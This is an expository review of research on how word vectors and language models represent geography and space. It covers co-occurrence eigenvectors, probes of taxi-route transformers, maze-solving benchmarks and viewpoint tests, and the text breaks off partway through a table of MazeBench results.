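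$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

A table entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they appear together more often. Dividing by the average of the two terms stops common words from dominating the table.

Training word2vec is roughly equivalent to finding word vectors whose dot products reproduce this table, so that $w_i\cdot w_j\approx M_{ij}$. Each component of these vectors, listed across all words, is an eigenvector of the table multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda}$. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table, so $M\varphi=\lambda\varphi$, where the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If the vectors have too few components to hold all the eigenvectors, they keep those with the largest eigenvalues.

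For places, Karkada and colleagues make one strong assumption. They suppose that the entry for two places depends only on the distance between them, through a single function $C$ that is the same everywhere on the map:

$$M_{ij}=C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

Suppose also that the places lie on a regular grid that wraps round at the edges. Moving every place one step in the same direction then leaves all distances, and so the whole table $C$, unchanged. The eigenvectors of a table with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves across the map, and each wave's eigenvalue is its strength in $C$, given by the Fourier transform. In the data on months and years, co-occurrence faded roughly exponentially with distance in time. This gives the longest waves the largest eigenvalues, so they become the main components of the word vectors.

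### Four towns round a lake

Towns A, B, C and D stand in that order round a lake, evenly spaced. Suppose that the co-occurrence entry is 1 for a town with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.2 for the town opposite:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.2&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&0.2\\0.2&0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0.2&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row adds up to 2.2, so the constant list (1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.2. The list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives A and C opposite signs. Multiplying it by the first row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and by the second row 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so its eigenvalue is 0.8. The list (0, 1, 0, −1), which gives B and D opposite signs, also has eigenvalue 0.8. The alternating list (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2.

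These are the waves of the general theory. The constant list has the largest eigenvalue but gives all four towns the same number, so it carries no information about position. The two lists with eigenvalue 0.8 are a cosine and a sine that go round the lake once, and the alternating list goes round twice. Scaling the two middle lists to length 1 and multiplying them by $\sqrt{0.8}$ gives each town two numbers:

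| Town | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.63 |
| C | −0.63 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −0.63 |

The towns now sit at the corners of a square, in the same order as around the lake, although the table contained no directions. A linear probe can turn the square into a map. If it uses only these two components and is trained on the true positions of A, B and C, it places D correctly, because only one point completes the square.

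The table does not determine the map's rotation, reflection or scale, however. The two middle eigenvalues are equal, so any rotated pair of axes would work as well, and training could place A at any angle. Going round the lake as A, D, C, B instead gives the same table, so the map and its mirror image fit it equally well. Towns 1 km apart and towns 100 km apart also produce the same square if their co-occurrence is the same. The probe gets all three from the true coordinates used to fit it.

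Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledged that their method could not tell north from south or east from west. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti and colleagues, 2022) lists this as a limit of earlier maps drawn from text. A language model that correctly identifies which of two cities is further north must have learned the orientation from something other than distance. It could have learned it from phrases such as "north of" or from words about climate.

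### Maps with edges

Real places don't wrap round, and they don't lie on a grid. For evenly spaced points on a line with two ends, Karkada and colleagues could still solve the problem if co-occurrence fades exponentially. The components remain sines and cosines, though they no longer complete a whole number of turns. A wave that turns through $k$ radians per unit of distance has the amplitude

$$a=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}}$$

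where $\sigma$ is the distance over which co-occurrence fades. The slowest wave rises along most of the line, so it is already a crude coordinate. A linear probe can add faster waves to straighten it, just as a sum of sines can approximate a straight line.

A map needs many waves, and faster waves have smaller amplitudes. Karkada and colleagues proved a bound on a probe's squared error for a regular grid in $D$ dimensions. The bound shrinks in proportion to $r^{-1/D}$, where $r$ is the number of components the probe uses, so halving it on a two-dimensional map takes about four times as many components. This may partly explain why probes of Llama-2 placed the world's cities much better than places within New York City, although there is also less text about each place in New York.

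For unevenly spaced places there is no formula, so Karkada and colleagues tested the theory numerically on the 48 contiguous US states. They built a table in which co-occurrence faded exponentially with the distance between the states' centres, calculated its eigenvectors, and drew each one as a coloured map. The main eigenvectors varied slowly across the country. They then drew the same maps for word vectors trained on English Wikipedia, the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma, and the internal activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B, and the patterns agreed well. For Gemma 2 they left out the first component, which responded to whether a state's name had two tokens, as "New York" does.

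They made this comparison by eye and chose the rate of fading the same way, though they report that the predicted patterns hardly depend on that rate. The agreement is therefore good evidence that nearby states have similar vectors but weak evidence for any particular law of fading, since many laws would predict the same slow waves.

The assumption also fails in some cases. For historical years, the word vectors follow the predicted curve except for kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. Geography presumably has similar exceptions, such as distant cities joined by trade or language. The simplest form of the theory also requires the table to have no negative eigenvalues, but Wikipedia's table has about as many negative as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues handle this with a weaker assumption, which lets them predict the relative sizes of the components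 well, but not their absolute sizes.

### Erasing the months

If the map came only from places being mentioned together, two towns that no text mentions together would have no relation in the model. Karkada and colleagues tested this on the months of the year, which form a circle of twelve as the towns form a circle of four. They describe the test as removing the sentences that name two months together, but they actually overwrote the 144 table entries that pair one month with another, setting each to the value for chance. This removes less information than deleting the sentences would, because the table still contained everything those sentences showed about months and other words.

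Word vectors with 1,000 components, from a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. Their dot products came close to the erased entries. Karkada and colleagues left out May when they looked for the circle because "may" is also a verb. A much smaller table of the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words also gave a circle. When the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months were no longer in order.

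The explanation is that many other words depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each word $i$ has a favourite time $t_i$, and that its probability at time $t$ is

$$P(i\mid t)=P_i\,\big(1+g(t-t_i)\big)$$

where $g$ is a bump that peaks at zero. If two words depend on each other only through the time of year, averaging over the year gives

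$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\big(1+K(t_i-t_j)\big)$$

for some function $K$ that depends only on $g$. The assumption about distance thus follows from the hidden variable, and it holds for seasonal words as well as for months. Each additional seasonal word makes the main eigenvalues larger, while the erased block stays at 144 entries. In a large vocabulary the erasure therefore hardly changes the main components.

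Karkada and colleagues expect the same for geography, though they ran the erasure only on months. Words like "bayou" and "prairie" would help a model place towns, as "ski" and "beach" help it place months, so it could put two villages near each other even if no text names both. Latent semantic analysis used the same effect to place cities that never appeared in the same paragraph.

This theory is about fixed word vectors, and the evidence that it extends to language models is that their activations look similar. The theory also explains only coarse position well, which fits Barenholtz's finding that both word vectors and Llama-2 order places poorly within a country.

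### Learning from stated distances

Text can also state spatial relations directly. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, invented a square city 100 km wide with 1,024 named places and a road every kilometre in both directions. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on sentences that gave the distance and compass bearing from one place to another. Because the city and its place names were new, the model could not have known anything about the city beforehand.

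Xia and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the pairs of places and tested it on the rest. Its average error was 0.11% for distance and 0.79% for bearing. When they trained it on 40%, the errors rose to 2.63% and 5.36%.

"Local" in the paper's title means that the text described one pair of places at a time, not that the places were close together. The training sentences could relate places on opposite sides of the city, so the test doesn't show whether a model can work out long distances from short ones. The text also gave far more information than the map required. With distance and bearing given, 1,023 well-chosen pairs are enough to fix every place relative to the first, and 40% of all pairs is about 200 times that number.

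The model's activations contained a map. Xia and colleagues trained a small neural network to read a place's coordinates from the model's last layer, and tested it on places left out of its training. The network's average error was 1.2 km, compared with 39 km for the model before it had seen the city. A linear probe had an error of 5 km.

Xia and colleagues also trained a version on questions and answers only. Its answers were even more accurate, with a distance error of 0.003%, but the coordinates read by the probe were now off by 23 km. They attribute this to the training signal, which came only from the answers and not from predicting the place names. The probe read only the last layer, so an earlier layer may have held a better map. But accurate answers about a pair of places evidently don't require coordinates that a probe can read precisely from the last layer.

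### From coordinates to routes

In a second stage, Xia and colleagues trained the model on the fastest routes between places, given as directions along named roads. Traffic speeds varied from road to road, so the fastest route depended on more than where it started and ended. They set aside 200 places for testing and asked the model for routes between them.

When these places had appeared in training routes to and from other places, but never with one another, 83.6% of the model's routes were exactly right. When they had appeared only in the first stage, in sentences about distance and bearing, none of its routes were exactly right. But these routes still ran in nearly the right direction, and on average they started 5 km from the correct starting point and ended 10 km from the correct endpoint. Without the first stage, both errors were about 50 km.

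The model could therefore use coordinates learned from one kind of sentence to get the general direction right in another, but not to find the route. One reason may be that route training made its map less accurate. In the version of the model that had seen the test places in routes, the probe's error grew from 1.2 km to 3.5 km, which is enough to put a place on the wrong road when there is a road every kilometre.

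A model trained only on routes, without the first stage, also learned enough geography for the probe to locate places to within about 11 km. Its routes rarely state the straight-line distance between two places, but each one gives lengths and compass directions that determine it.

The model also handled detours poorly. Xia and colleagues took 10,000 routes that the model had got right, altered one step on the fastest road, and let the model continue. When they swapped the road for another, the model chose a usable next road only 12% of the time and finished on average 27 km from its destination. It recovered better at junctions where the training routes often turned, though the frequency of those turns would not matter to a driver with a complete map.

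### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier found the same weakness on the street plan of Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, they converted taxi trips into sequences of tokens. Each sequence gives a starting point and a destination, then a compass direction for each turn ("N", "SW" and so on). They trained transformers from scratch on three versions of the rides: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks.

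The networks did very well on the usual tests. The next turn they rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time. For pairs of points that had not occurred together in training, the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a network has learned a map, though, as Vafa and colleagues show with a game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 high, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Similarly, many city intersections allow the same turns, so a network can mistake one for another and still choose a legal turn.

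A stricter test compares two different routes to the same intersection that have the same final destination. The same directions are possible after either route, so a network with the right map should accept the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues scored this "compression" from 0 to 1. They also replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, keeping the destination within reach, and counted the rides that remained legal to the end.

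| Training rides | Compression | Legal rides, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, street lengths varied | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The performance of the two networks trained on shortest paths collapsed after a few detours. A detour leads to sequences that no shortest path contains, so training had not required the networks to learn how to continue them. Networks trained on random graphs used the degree shortcut for much the same reason.

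Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from 6,400 rides generated by the random-walk network. Their algorithm added a false street only when the true streets could not account for a ride. The resulting map had some streets that pointed in impossible directions and others that passed over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct rides at the network's error rate, and those rides gave a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map".

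### A faithful map and a lost driver

The failure was partly due to too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. An ordinary transformer then kept 85% of rides legal when random detours replaced 75% of its turns. Adding a second training goal, predicting the network's own next internal state from its current state and the next turn, raised this to 95%. This goal rewards keeping a compact running record of the situation. Training to predict several turns ahead did equally well on this test. Compression rose only to 0.65 for the ordinary network and 0.71 with the second goal.

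Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of Vafa and colleagues' random-walk network. They averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection, giving each intersection its own direction. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the current intersection at least 90% of the time by comparing a new activation with these averages. A linear probe on these directions predicted latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ of 0.988.

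The network also used this information. When a taxi was one move from its goal, Beckmann and colleagues edited the network's activations, subtracting the direction representing the taxi's real intersection and adding the one representing another intersection next to the same goal. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then output the correct move from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in only 8% of cases when the added direction represented a random intersection.

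The model's activations also encoded the streets. Given the activations and the next move, a set of linear probes identified the next intersection for 89% of legal moves at intersections not used to fit the probes. A separate signal, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant goals.

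The errors came from the network's estimate of the taxi's position. The network represents about 4,500 intersections as directions in its activations, and these directions overlap because 90% of their variation lies in 244 of the 1,600 dimensions. If the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can exceed it, and the network can then make a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. Many of these mix-ups don't cause an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions.

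The signal weakens most when a ride has lasted at least 60 moves and the goal is at least 20 moves away. Only 0.1% of training positions meet both conditions, compared with 5.4% of positions in the rides used to reconstruct the map. Those rides typically linked points 32 moves apart, whereas training rides began about 9 moves from their goal. This also accounts for the poor compression score. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the activations showed the right intersection at the end of both routes, and the errors came in the continuations.

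Strengthening the signal for the true intersection throughout each ride raised the share of legal rides from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. In a version of the detour test that always forces the legal turn the network rates least likely, success rose from 63% to 72%. These gains support the diagnosis of a weak position signal, but more than a quarter of the detours still failed, so that weakness is probably not the whole cause.

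Their defence also covers only the random-walk network. They ran the same measurements on the others:

| Training rides | Intersections identified reliably | Streets recovered by probes | Error in steering by the compass | Detours survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 13% | 24% | 26° | 0% |
| Shortest paths, street lengths varied | 17% | 12% | 23° | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89% | 18° | 63% |

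The networks trained on shortest paths represent the rough direction of the goal but very little of the street layout, so the conclusion of Vafa and colleagues holds for them. Their probe identified the current intersection about 91% of the time in the first of these networks, but that figure may be high because it was averaged over rides, which gives busy intersections more weight.

### What coordinates leave out

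Knowing that four towns form a square is not enough to tell whether a road runs from town A to town B or a mountain stands between them. If every road in a region is open in both directions, coordinates may be enough to get from one place to another, since a traveller can keep moving towards the goal. In Manhattan, where many streets are one-way, a traveller also needs to know how the intersections are linked and to keep track of which one they are at.

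Xia and colleagues' model had coordinates for its 200 test places but could not produce any correct routes between them until those places had appeared in other routes. The taxi network trained on shortest paths almost always produced correct routes, but it had no usable street plan. The random-walk network had both the coordinates and the streets, and still went wrong on long rides. So a high probe score for latitude and longitude doesn't predict whether a model can plan a new route, and correct routes don't show that the model has a map.

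Training data seems to determine whether a network learns a map. Random walks reach intersections from many directions and leave in many directions, so predicting the next turn requires knowing the streets. On shortest paths, most turns can be predicted from the direction of the goal. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A network trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly after forced detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

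The taxi data sets also differed in size, with 91 million random walks and 2.9 million shortest paths. But the network trained on 31 million shortest paths with varied street lengths handled detours no better than the one trained on 2.9 million. The variety of the routes therefore probably mattered more than their number.

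## Testing language models on space described in words

Questions in words require a model to produce the answer itself, whereas a probe can supply part of the map it seems to find. The tests below use only text. Some are about the real Earth, and others describe a maze or a room that the model can't have encountered before.

### Land or water

In August 2025 a blogger writing as henry published a series of world maps in *how does a blind model see the earth*. To draw each map, henry laid a grid of points over the globe, usually 2 degrees apart, or 16,200 in all. For each point, henry gave the model the latitude and longitude in a separate prompt and told it to answer only "Land" or "Water". Then henry rescaled the model's probabilities for the two words to add up to 1 and shaded the point accordingly. Where a company doesn't reveal these probabilities, henry usually asked each question four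 times and used the share of "Land" answers.

Larger models generally drew more accurate maps. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which learned from text alone, the model with 500 million parameters answered "Land" everywhere. A model three times as large put land mainly in the north-east, and the 7-billion-parameter model showed the Americas and Oceania as smooth blobs separate from Eurasia. Larger versions drew recognisable outlines of Africa and South America. But a version of Qwen 2.5 adapted to programming drew a much worse map than its ordinary counterpart, and Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, did worse than Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, which also learned from text alone.

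Henry argued that the smooth outlines are evidence against memorisation, since a model that remembered particular places should show spikes of land around cities. Readers replied that Wikipedia and public databases contain enormous numbers of coordinates. These points are compatible, because nearly every coordinate in a list of towns is on land. A network that had learned roughly where those coordinates are common, and filled in the gaps, would draw similar smooth outlines.

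Two details suggest that the models do interpolate between numbers. One of the Qwen maps contains a cross along the points where latitude and longitude are the same number, a pattern unrelated to geography. One reader also tried what3words, which labels each small square of the Earth with three unrelated words, so neighbouring labels have nothing in common. In a single attempt, GPT-5 concluded that a label in central London was probably at sea, even with web search.

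The maps add to the probing results by showing that location information reaches the model's answers, at arbitrary points and without a fitted function in between. They don't show how the model stores that information. One reader proposed a harder question, which asks whether you would be on land after travelling a given number of miles north and east from Paris. A model would then have to combine a known location with a movement, so a list of coordinates alone would not be enough.

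Henry deliberately didn't score the maps, and people judge them differently by eye. Willison (2025) counted the map from Gemini 2.5 Flash among the better ones, while henry was unsure what to make of the Gemini maps. *GPT4GEO* (2023) describes an earlier test with measurable answers, in which GPT-4 had to give the elevation at ten evenly spaced points along lines across the Alps and northern Italy. It concludes that the model had a good sense of elevation in that region.

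### Lists of links and grids of characters

If a model builds a layout from a description, the form of the description shouldn't matter much. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving four models from 2025 mazes in two written forms. One form lists every pair of connected cells by their coordinates. The other types out the maze row by row, with a full stop for an open cell and a "#" for a wall. The start and the goal were in opposite corners. The table gives the percentage of 50 mazes that each model solved at each size when told to reason step by step.

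| Model | 5×5, list | 5×5, grid | 7×7, list | 7×7, grid | 9×9, list | 9×9, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 | 34 | 80 | 16 | 42 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 26 | 60 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 40 | 14 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 12 |

Without an instruction to reason first, Gemini scored 8% on 5 by 5 mazes given as lists and 34% on those given as grids. With the instruction, it scored 86% on lists and still 34% on grids. These results are hard to explain if the model turns both forms into the same internal layout before looking for a route. Step-by-step reasoning helps the search, so it should then help with both forms. The model should also fail on mostly the same mazes in both, apart from differences caused by misreading the text.

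The simplest explanation is that the model searches the text it has been given. A list of links already contains the table of connections, but with a grid the model must first build that table. The grid's row labels, quotation marks and commas probably make this harder.

But the grid scores look suspicious. Four models whose scores on lists differ widely all score between 26% and 34% on 5 by 5 grids and between 10% and 14% on 9 by 9 grids, which suggests that something in the test limits the scores. The cause may be the marking, which accepts only an exact match with the stored solution, although the mazes contain loops and can have several equally good routes. It may also be the way the grids are drawn. The list format allows a wall between any two neighbouring cells, which a grid of characters can show only at about twice the size. The sample grid in the paper has four rows of four characters,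 and walls block its exit on both sides, so it has no solution. This may be a careless illustration, but if the test grids had the same fault, no model could have done well on them.

*Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026) avoided these problems and still found a format effect, though its size depended on the model. The study used mazes with exactly one route between any two cells and accepted as correct any fully legal path to the goal. On mazes from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7, DeepSeek-V3 solved 70% when it received a list of the open cells, 53% when it received sentences and 30% when it received a typed map. Llama 3.3 did about equally well with the list and the sentences (17% and 18%) but solved only 2% from the map. GPT-4o solved between 9% and 15% with each of the three formats.

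*Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), a study of people and models steering through a maze together, gives its models the maze as a list of links rather than as a grid because earlier work had found grids much harder for them.

Li and colleagues also asked each model four questions about distances in one maze, the last identical to the first. They concluded that models treat each question separately instead of building up knowledge of the maze, but their observations were mixed. Gemini and GPT-5-mini worked out the repeated answer from scratch, while Claude often referred to its earlier analysis and reused the distances. Working out an answer again also does not show that a model lacks an internal layout of the maze.

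### Longer routes through larger mazes

*Lost in Aggregation* also shows how quickly language models can get worse at solving mazes as the mazes grow. It covers three chat models from 2024, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, which newer models have long overtaken. DeepSeek-V3 solved 96% of 3 by 3 mazes, 6% of 10 by 10 mazes and none of the larger ones. The other two solved at most 2% of mazes at every size from 7 by 7 up.

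Jiang and colleagues then asked the same models single questions about the same mazes, such as which directions are open from a cell or which branch at a junction leads to the goal. On 10 by 10 mazes the models got 30% to 75% of these right, depending on the question. They concluded that the models have the separate skills but can't combine them over a long route.

The separate skills are weaker than that conclusion suggests. At 10 by 10, the three models scored 34% to 38% on the question about open directions, against 25% for guessing among the four options. In the routes they wrote at that size, about 73% of moves neither hit a wall nor jumped to a non-adjacent cell. A route between opposite corners takes at least 18 moves, so if errors were independent, the chance of making 18 valid moves in a row would be $0.73^{18}$, or about 0.3%. Jiang and colleagues did a similar calculation for junctions.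 With 48% accuracy per junction and an average of 5.5 junctions, they expected $0.48^{5.5}\approx 2\%$ of routes to succeed, which matched what they observed. Ordinary error rates, compounded along the route, are therefore enough to produce most of the collapse.

The models also made worse choices at each junction when they were in the middle of a route, which suggests a further effect that multiplication can't explain.

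| Maze size | Right branch, asked as a single question | Right branch, while writing a route |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 52% | 43% |
| 10×10 | 48% | 30% |
| 30×30 | 40% | 12% |

However, the single question names the junction, while a model writing a route has to keep track of its own position. The models often lost track, and jumps to a non-adjacent cell rose from 8% of moves in the smallest mazes to 38% at 20 by 20. A model that is wrong about its position will probably choose the wrong branch too, so much of the widening gap may come from losing track of position, the same fault that Beckmann and colleagues found in the taxi network.

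Jiang and colleagues also let a simple program walk the corridors and retreat from dead ends, and asked the model only which branch to take at each junction. GPT-4o's success rose from 2% to 94% in 7 by 7 mazes and from 0% to 70% in 15 by 15 mazes. These gains are weaker evidence of the model's judgement than they seem, because a program that always backs out of dead ends will eventually reach many goals even if the branches are chosen at random. In the 15 by 15 mazes, GPT-4o needed 115 junction decisions and 650 steps on average, although such a maze has fewer than 450 open squares.

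Training on small mazes didn't prepare a model for larger ones either, though training on large mazes did carry over to smaller ones. Li and colleagues trained the older language model T5 on 8,000 mazes of one size and tested it on several sizes. After training on 5 by 5 mazes, it found the right path in 81% of new 5 by 5 mazes, 41% of 6 by 6 mazes and 9% of 9 by 9 mazes. After training on 9 by 9 mazes, it solved 54% of mazes that size and 78% of 5 by 5 mazes.

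### Newer models on typed grids

Results from the second half of 2026 contradict the claim that language models can't work from a typed grid. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on mazes and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. It presented every board both as a picture and as a grid of characters. The table gives percentages for the character grids only. For the second column, the model wrote up to three moves at a time and then received the updated board. For the third, it had to say where the player stood after 5 to 20 given moves.

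| Model | Maze, whole route at once | Maze, three moves at a time | Maze, position after moves | Sokoban, whole plan at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| GPT-6.1 | 82 | 96 | 82 | 66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 49 | 84 | 72 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 8 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash's 34% isn't exact, because Zhang and colleagues replayed each answer in a game engine, counted any working route, and allowed three times as many moves as a reference solution needed. Their mazes also have randomly placed walls, and random moves solved about 7% of them. Still, a model that solves 99% of typed mazes in one answer must be able to find the neighbours of a cell in a grid of characters. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 also kept track of position far better than the chat models of 2024.

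The Sokoban tracking tests used 6 by 6 and 8 by 8 boards, so they don't show how well the newest models would perform on typed 30 by 30 mazes. Both models also made planning errors, failing at least a fifth of the Sokoban levels when they had to write the whole plan at once.

The table's most informative comparison for transformers is between the two Qwen models with 8 billion parameters, which share one architecture but differ in the training they received after the initial stage. One solved 49% of the mazes and the other 8%, no better than random moves. Since both have the same number of layers and the same position signal, the difference must come from what training taught them to do with these.

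Some of the weaker models can apply the rules of Sokoban. When Zhang and colleagues told three of the open models what the next two cells contained, the models predicted the result of a move correctly in 89% to 98% of cases. They did little better than chance when they had to find those cells on the board themselves.

Exploring a maze without a map is harder. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), the model gets only a written observation after each move and has to work out the layout from that history. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Light and two other small models did no better than a random walk on mazes of 5 by 4 cells or larger. These results don't show how larger models would perform.

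### Questions from another viewpoint

Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, used MentalMap, a benchmark that describes 100 computer-generated houses in words, to test how language models handle changes of viewpoint. Its questions have six levels. The lowest covers facts stated in the text, the fourth covers directions after a turn or from another viewpoint, and the fifth covers changes to the scene after events such as moving an object. Pan and colleagues tested 13 models in eight languages.

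In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 89% on stated facts, 26% on viewpoint questions (about 23% in the paper's text, but 26% in its results table) and 57% on events. The drop on viewpoint questions appeared in every language. Wherever a model scored above 40% on facts, its viewpoint score was less than half its facts score.

DeepSeek's 26% is the average of two conditions. It scored 10% when told to answer directly and 43% when told to reason step by step. But the step-by-step instruction lowered the viewpoint scores of GPT-4o by 4 points and of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 15.

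The wording mattered much more for facts than for viewpoint. DeepSeek scored 46% on facts in Arabic and 95% when a structured format replaced ordinary sentences. On viewpoint, it scored 23% in Arabic and 22% in the structured format, close to its English score. Difficulty understanding the language therefore doesn't explain the drop.

Some of the scores are too low to reflect a lack of ability. On the task of turning on the spot, with direct prompts in English, DeepSeek and Qwen3.5-Flash got 0% and GPT-4o 2%, while the much smaller Gemma 2 got 37%. A model that picked directions at random would sometimes be right, so a score of zero suggests that the strong models followed a different convention from the one in the answer key, or phrased their answers in a way the scorer rejected. On a yes-or-no task at the same level, some scores are too high to reflect ability. The smallest model, with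 1.7 billion parameters, scored 100% in Arabic and Thai and between 0% and 2% in the other six languages. A model that always gave the same answer could get such scores only if nearly all the questions had the same correct answer. Pan and colleagues recalculated the scores without this task, and the drop remained in 69 of 72 combinations of model and language.

### The working-memory explanation

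Pan and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language. The participants read the description on a screen and typed their answers, without making notes or drawings. Skipped questions counted as wrong. They scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages and between 35% and 45% on the questions about events. Pan and colleagues infer that the difficulty comes from presenting space purely as text, and that the most likely cause in both people and models is limited verbal working memory, the amount one can hold in mind at once.

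The pilot is a reason not to treat a low score at this level as proof that machines lack something people have. It is weaker support for the working-memory explanation, because limited memory should produce poor scores, not a score of exactly zero in eight separate groups, especially as the sample included the yes-or-no task. Skipped questions probably explain some of the zeros, and the scoring problems that affected the strong models may explain more. Pan and colleagues also deliberately chose harder questions for the pilot, so the human scores can't be compared directly with the models' averages.

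A person has to hold the turned room in mind, whereas a transformer keeps every token of the description available but has a limited number of steps in which to process it. Written reasoning adds steps, which could explain the gain from 10% to 43% but not the losses of GPT-4o and Gemini. Pan and colleagues predict that allowing notes should raise viewpoint scores from about 14% to between 35% and 50% while changing scores on the lower levels by no more than 5 points. They plan to test this on both people and models, which could settle the matter. Telling DeepSeek to reason step by step already raised its score on facts by 14 points, which suggests that written steps help with more than viewpoint.

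### Left and right in a described room

A second benchmark, *SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026), separates changing viewpoint from understanding a description that someone gives from their own viewpoint. Annotators described photographs of rooms in three ways: relative to an observer or a piece of furniture ("to the left of the bed"), by compass directions and other fixed references, or with a mixture of both. The models received only the text, and most of them had 7 to 14 billion parameters. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, answered 89% of the questions correctly when the descriptions used fixed references, 76% when they used the mixture and 59% when they were relative to an observer or a piece of furniture.

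Only 46 questions use observer-centred descriptions, and their mix of question types differs from the rest. Both sets include questions about where objects lie relative to one another, and on these DeepSeek got 50 of 56 right with fixed references and 12 of 28 with observer-centred ones. The samples are small, but the gap is too wide to be chance. Ambiguous wording may explain part of it, because "left of the bed" can mean the bed's left or the observer's. Wen and colleagues found the same ambiguity in labels for photographs.

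The questions that required a change of viewpoint came with the other two kinds of description. DeepSeek answered 86% of these 117 questions correctly, compared with 75% of the plain questions of position. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters got 34% right, while guessing gives about 25%. Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that models fail badly at taking another perspective therefore holds for the small models but not for the largest one they tested. All the models reasoned in writing before they answered, which may be why DeepSeek did so much better here than its successor did with direct prompts in MentalMap.

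Jiang and colleagues highlight an error about a person lying on their back with their head to the north. Seen from above, the person is facing the viewer, so their left hand points east. Models tended to answer "west", which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the habit of pairing "left" with "west" in text. But west is the right answer for someone who stands facing north, or who lies on their stomach with their head to the north, so the error could equally come from a model that correctly worked out which way is left of north but overlooked the words "on their back".

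People who can see the scene score far higher than the models. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) reports an average human score of 88% on a benchmark with pictures, against 61% for GPT-5.4, the best model that answered in text. The widest gap on any single task was on perspective, where people scored 51 points higher than the best model.

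## Testing current models on mazes and mental rotation

A model that receives a maze as a picture has to find the walls before it can look for a route. Researchers can't tell from the answer alone which step caused an error, or how the model reached a correct answer. They have therefore varied how much a model may write before answering, whether it sees the maze or reads it as text, and whether it may use tools.

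### A hundred maze pictures

*From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) introduced MazeBench, a set of 110 computer-generated maze images, and tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba on it in March and April 2026. The 100 core mazes range from 5 by 5 to 13 by 13 cells, and ten harder ones measure 20 by 20. The models had to report whether a route from start to goal exists, the length of the shortest route and its moves. An answer counted as correct only if every part was right. The models could not use tools or run code.

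Users of these models can often set a reasoning budget, which controls how much the model writes for itself before it answers. The table shows how many of the 100 core mazes each model solved.

| Model | No reasoning | Low budget | Medium budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 | not tested |
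| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | not tested |

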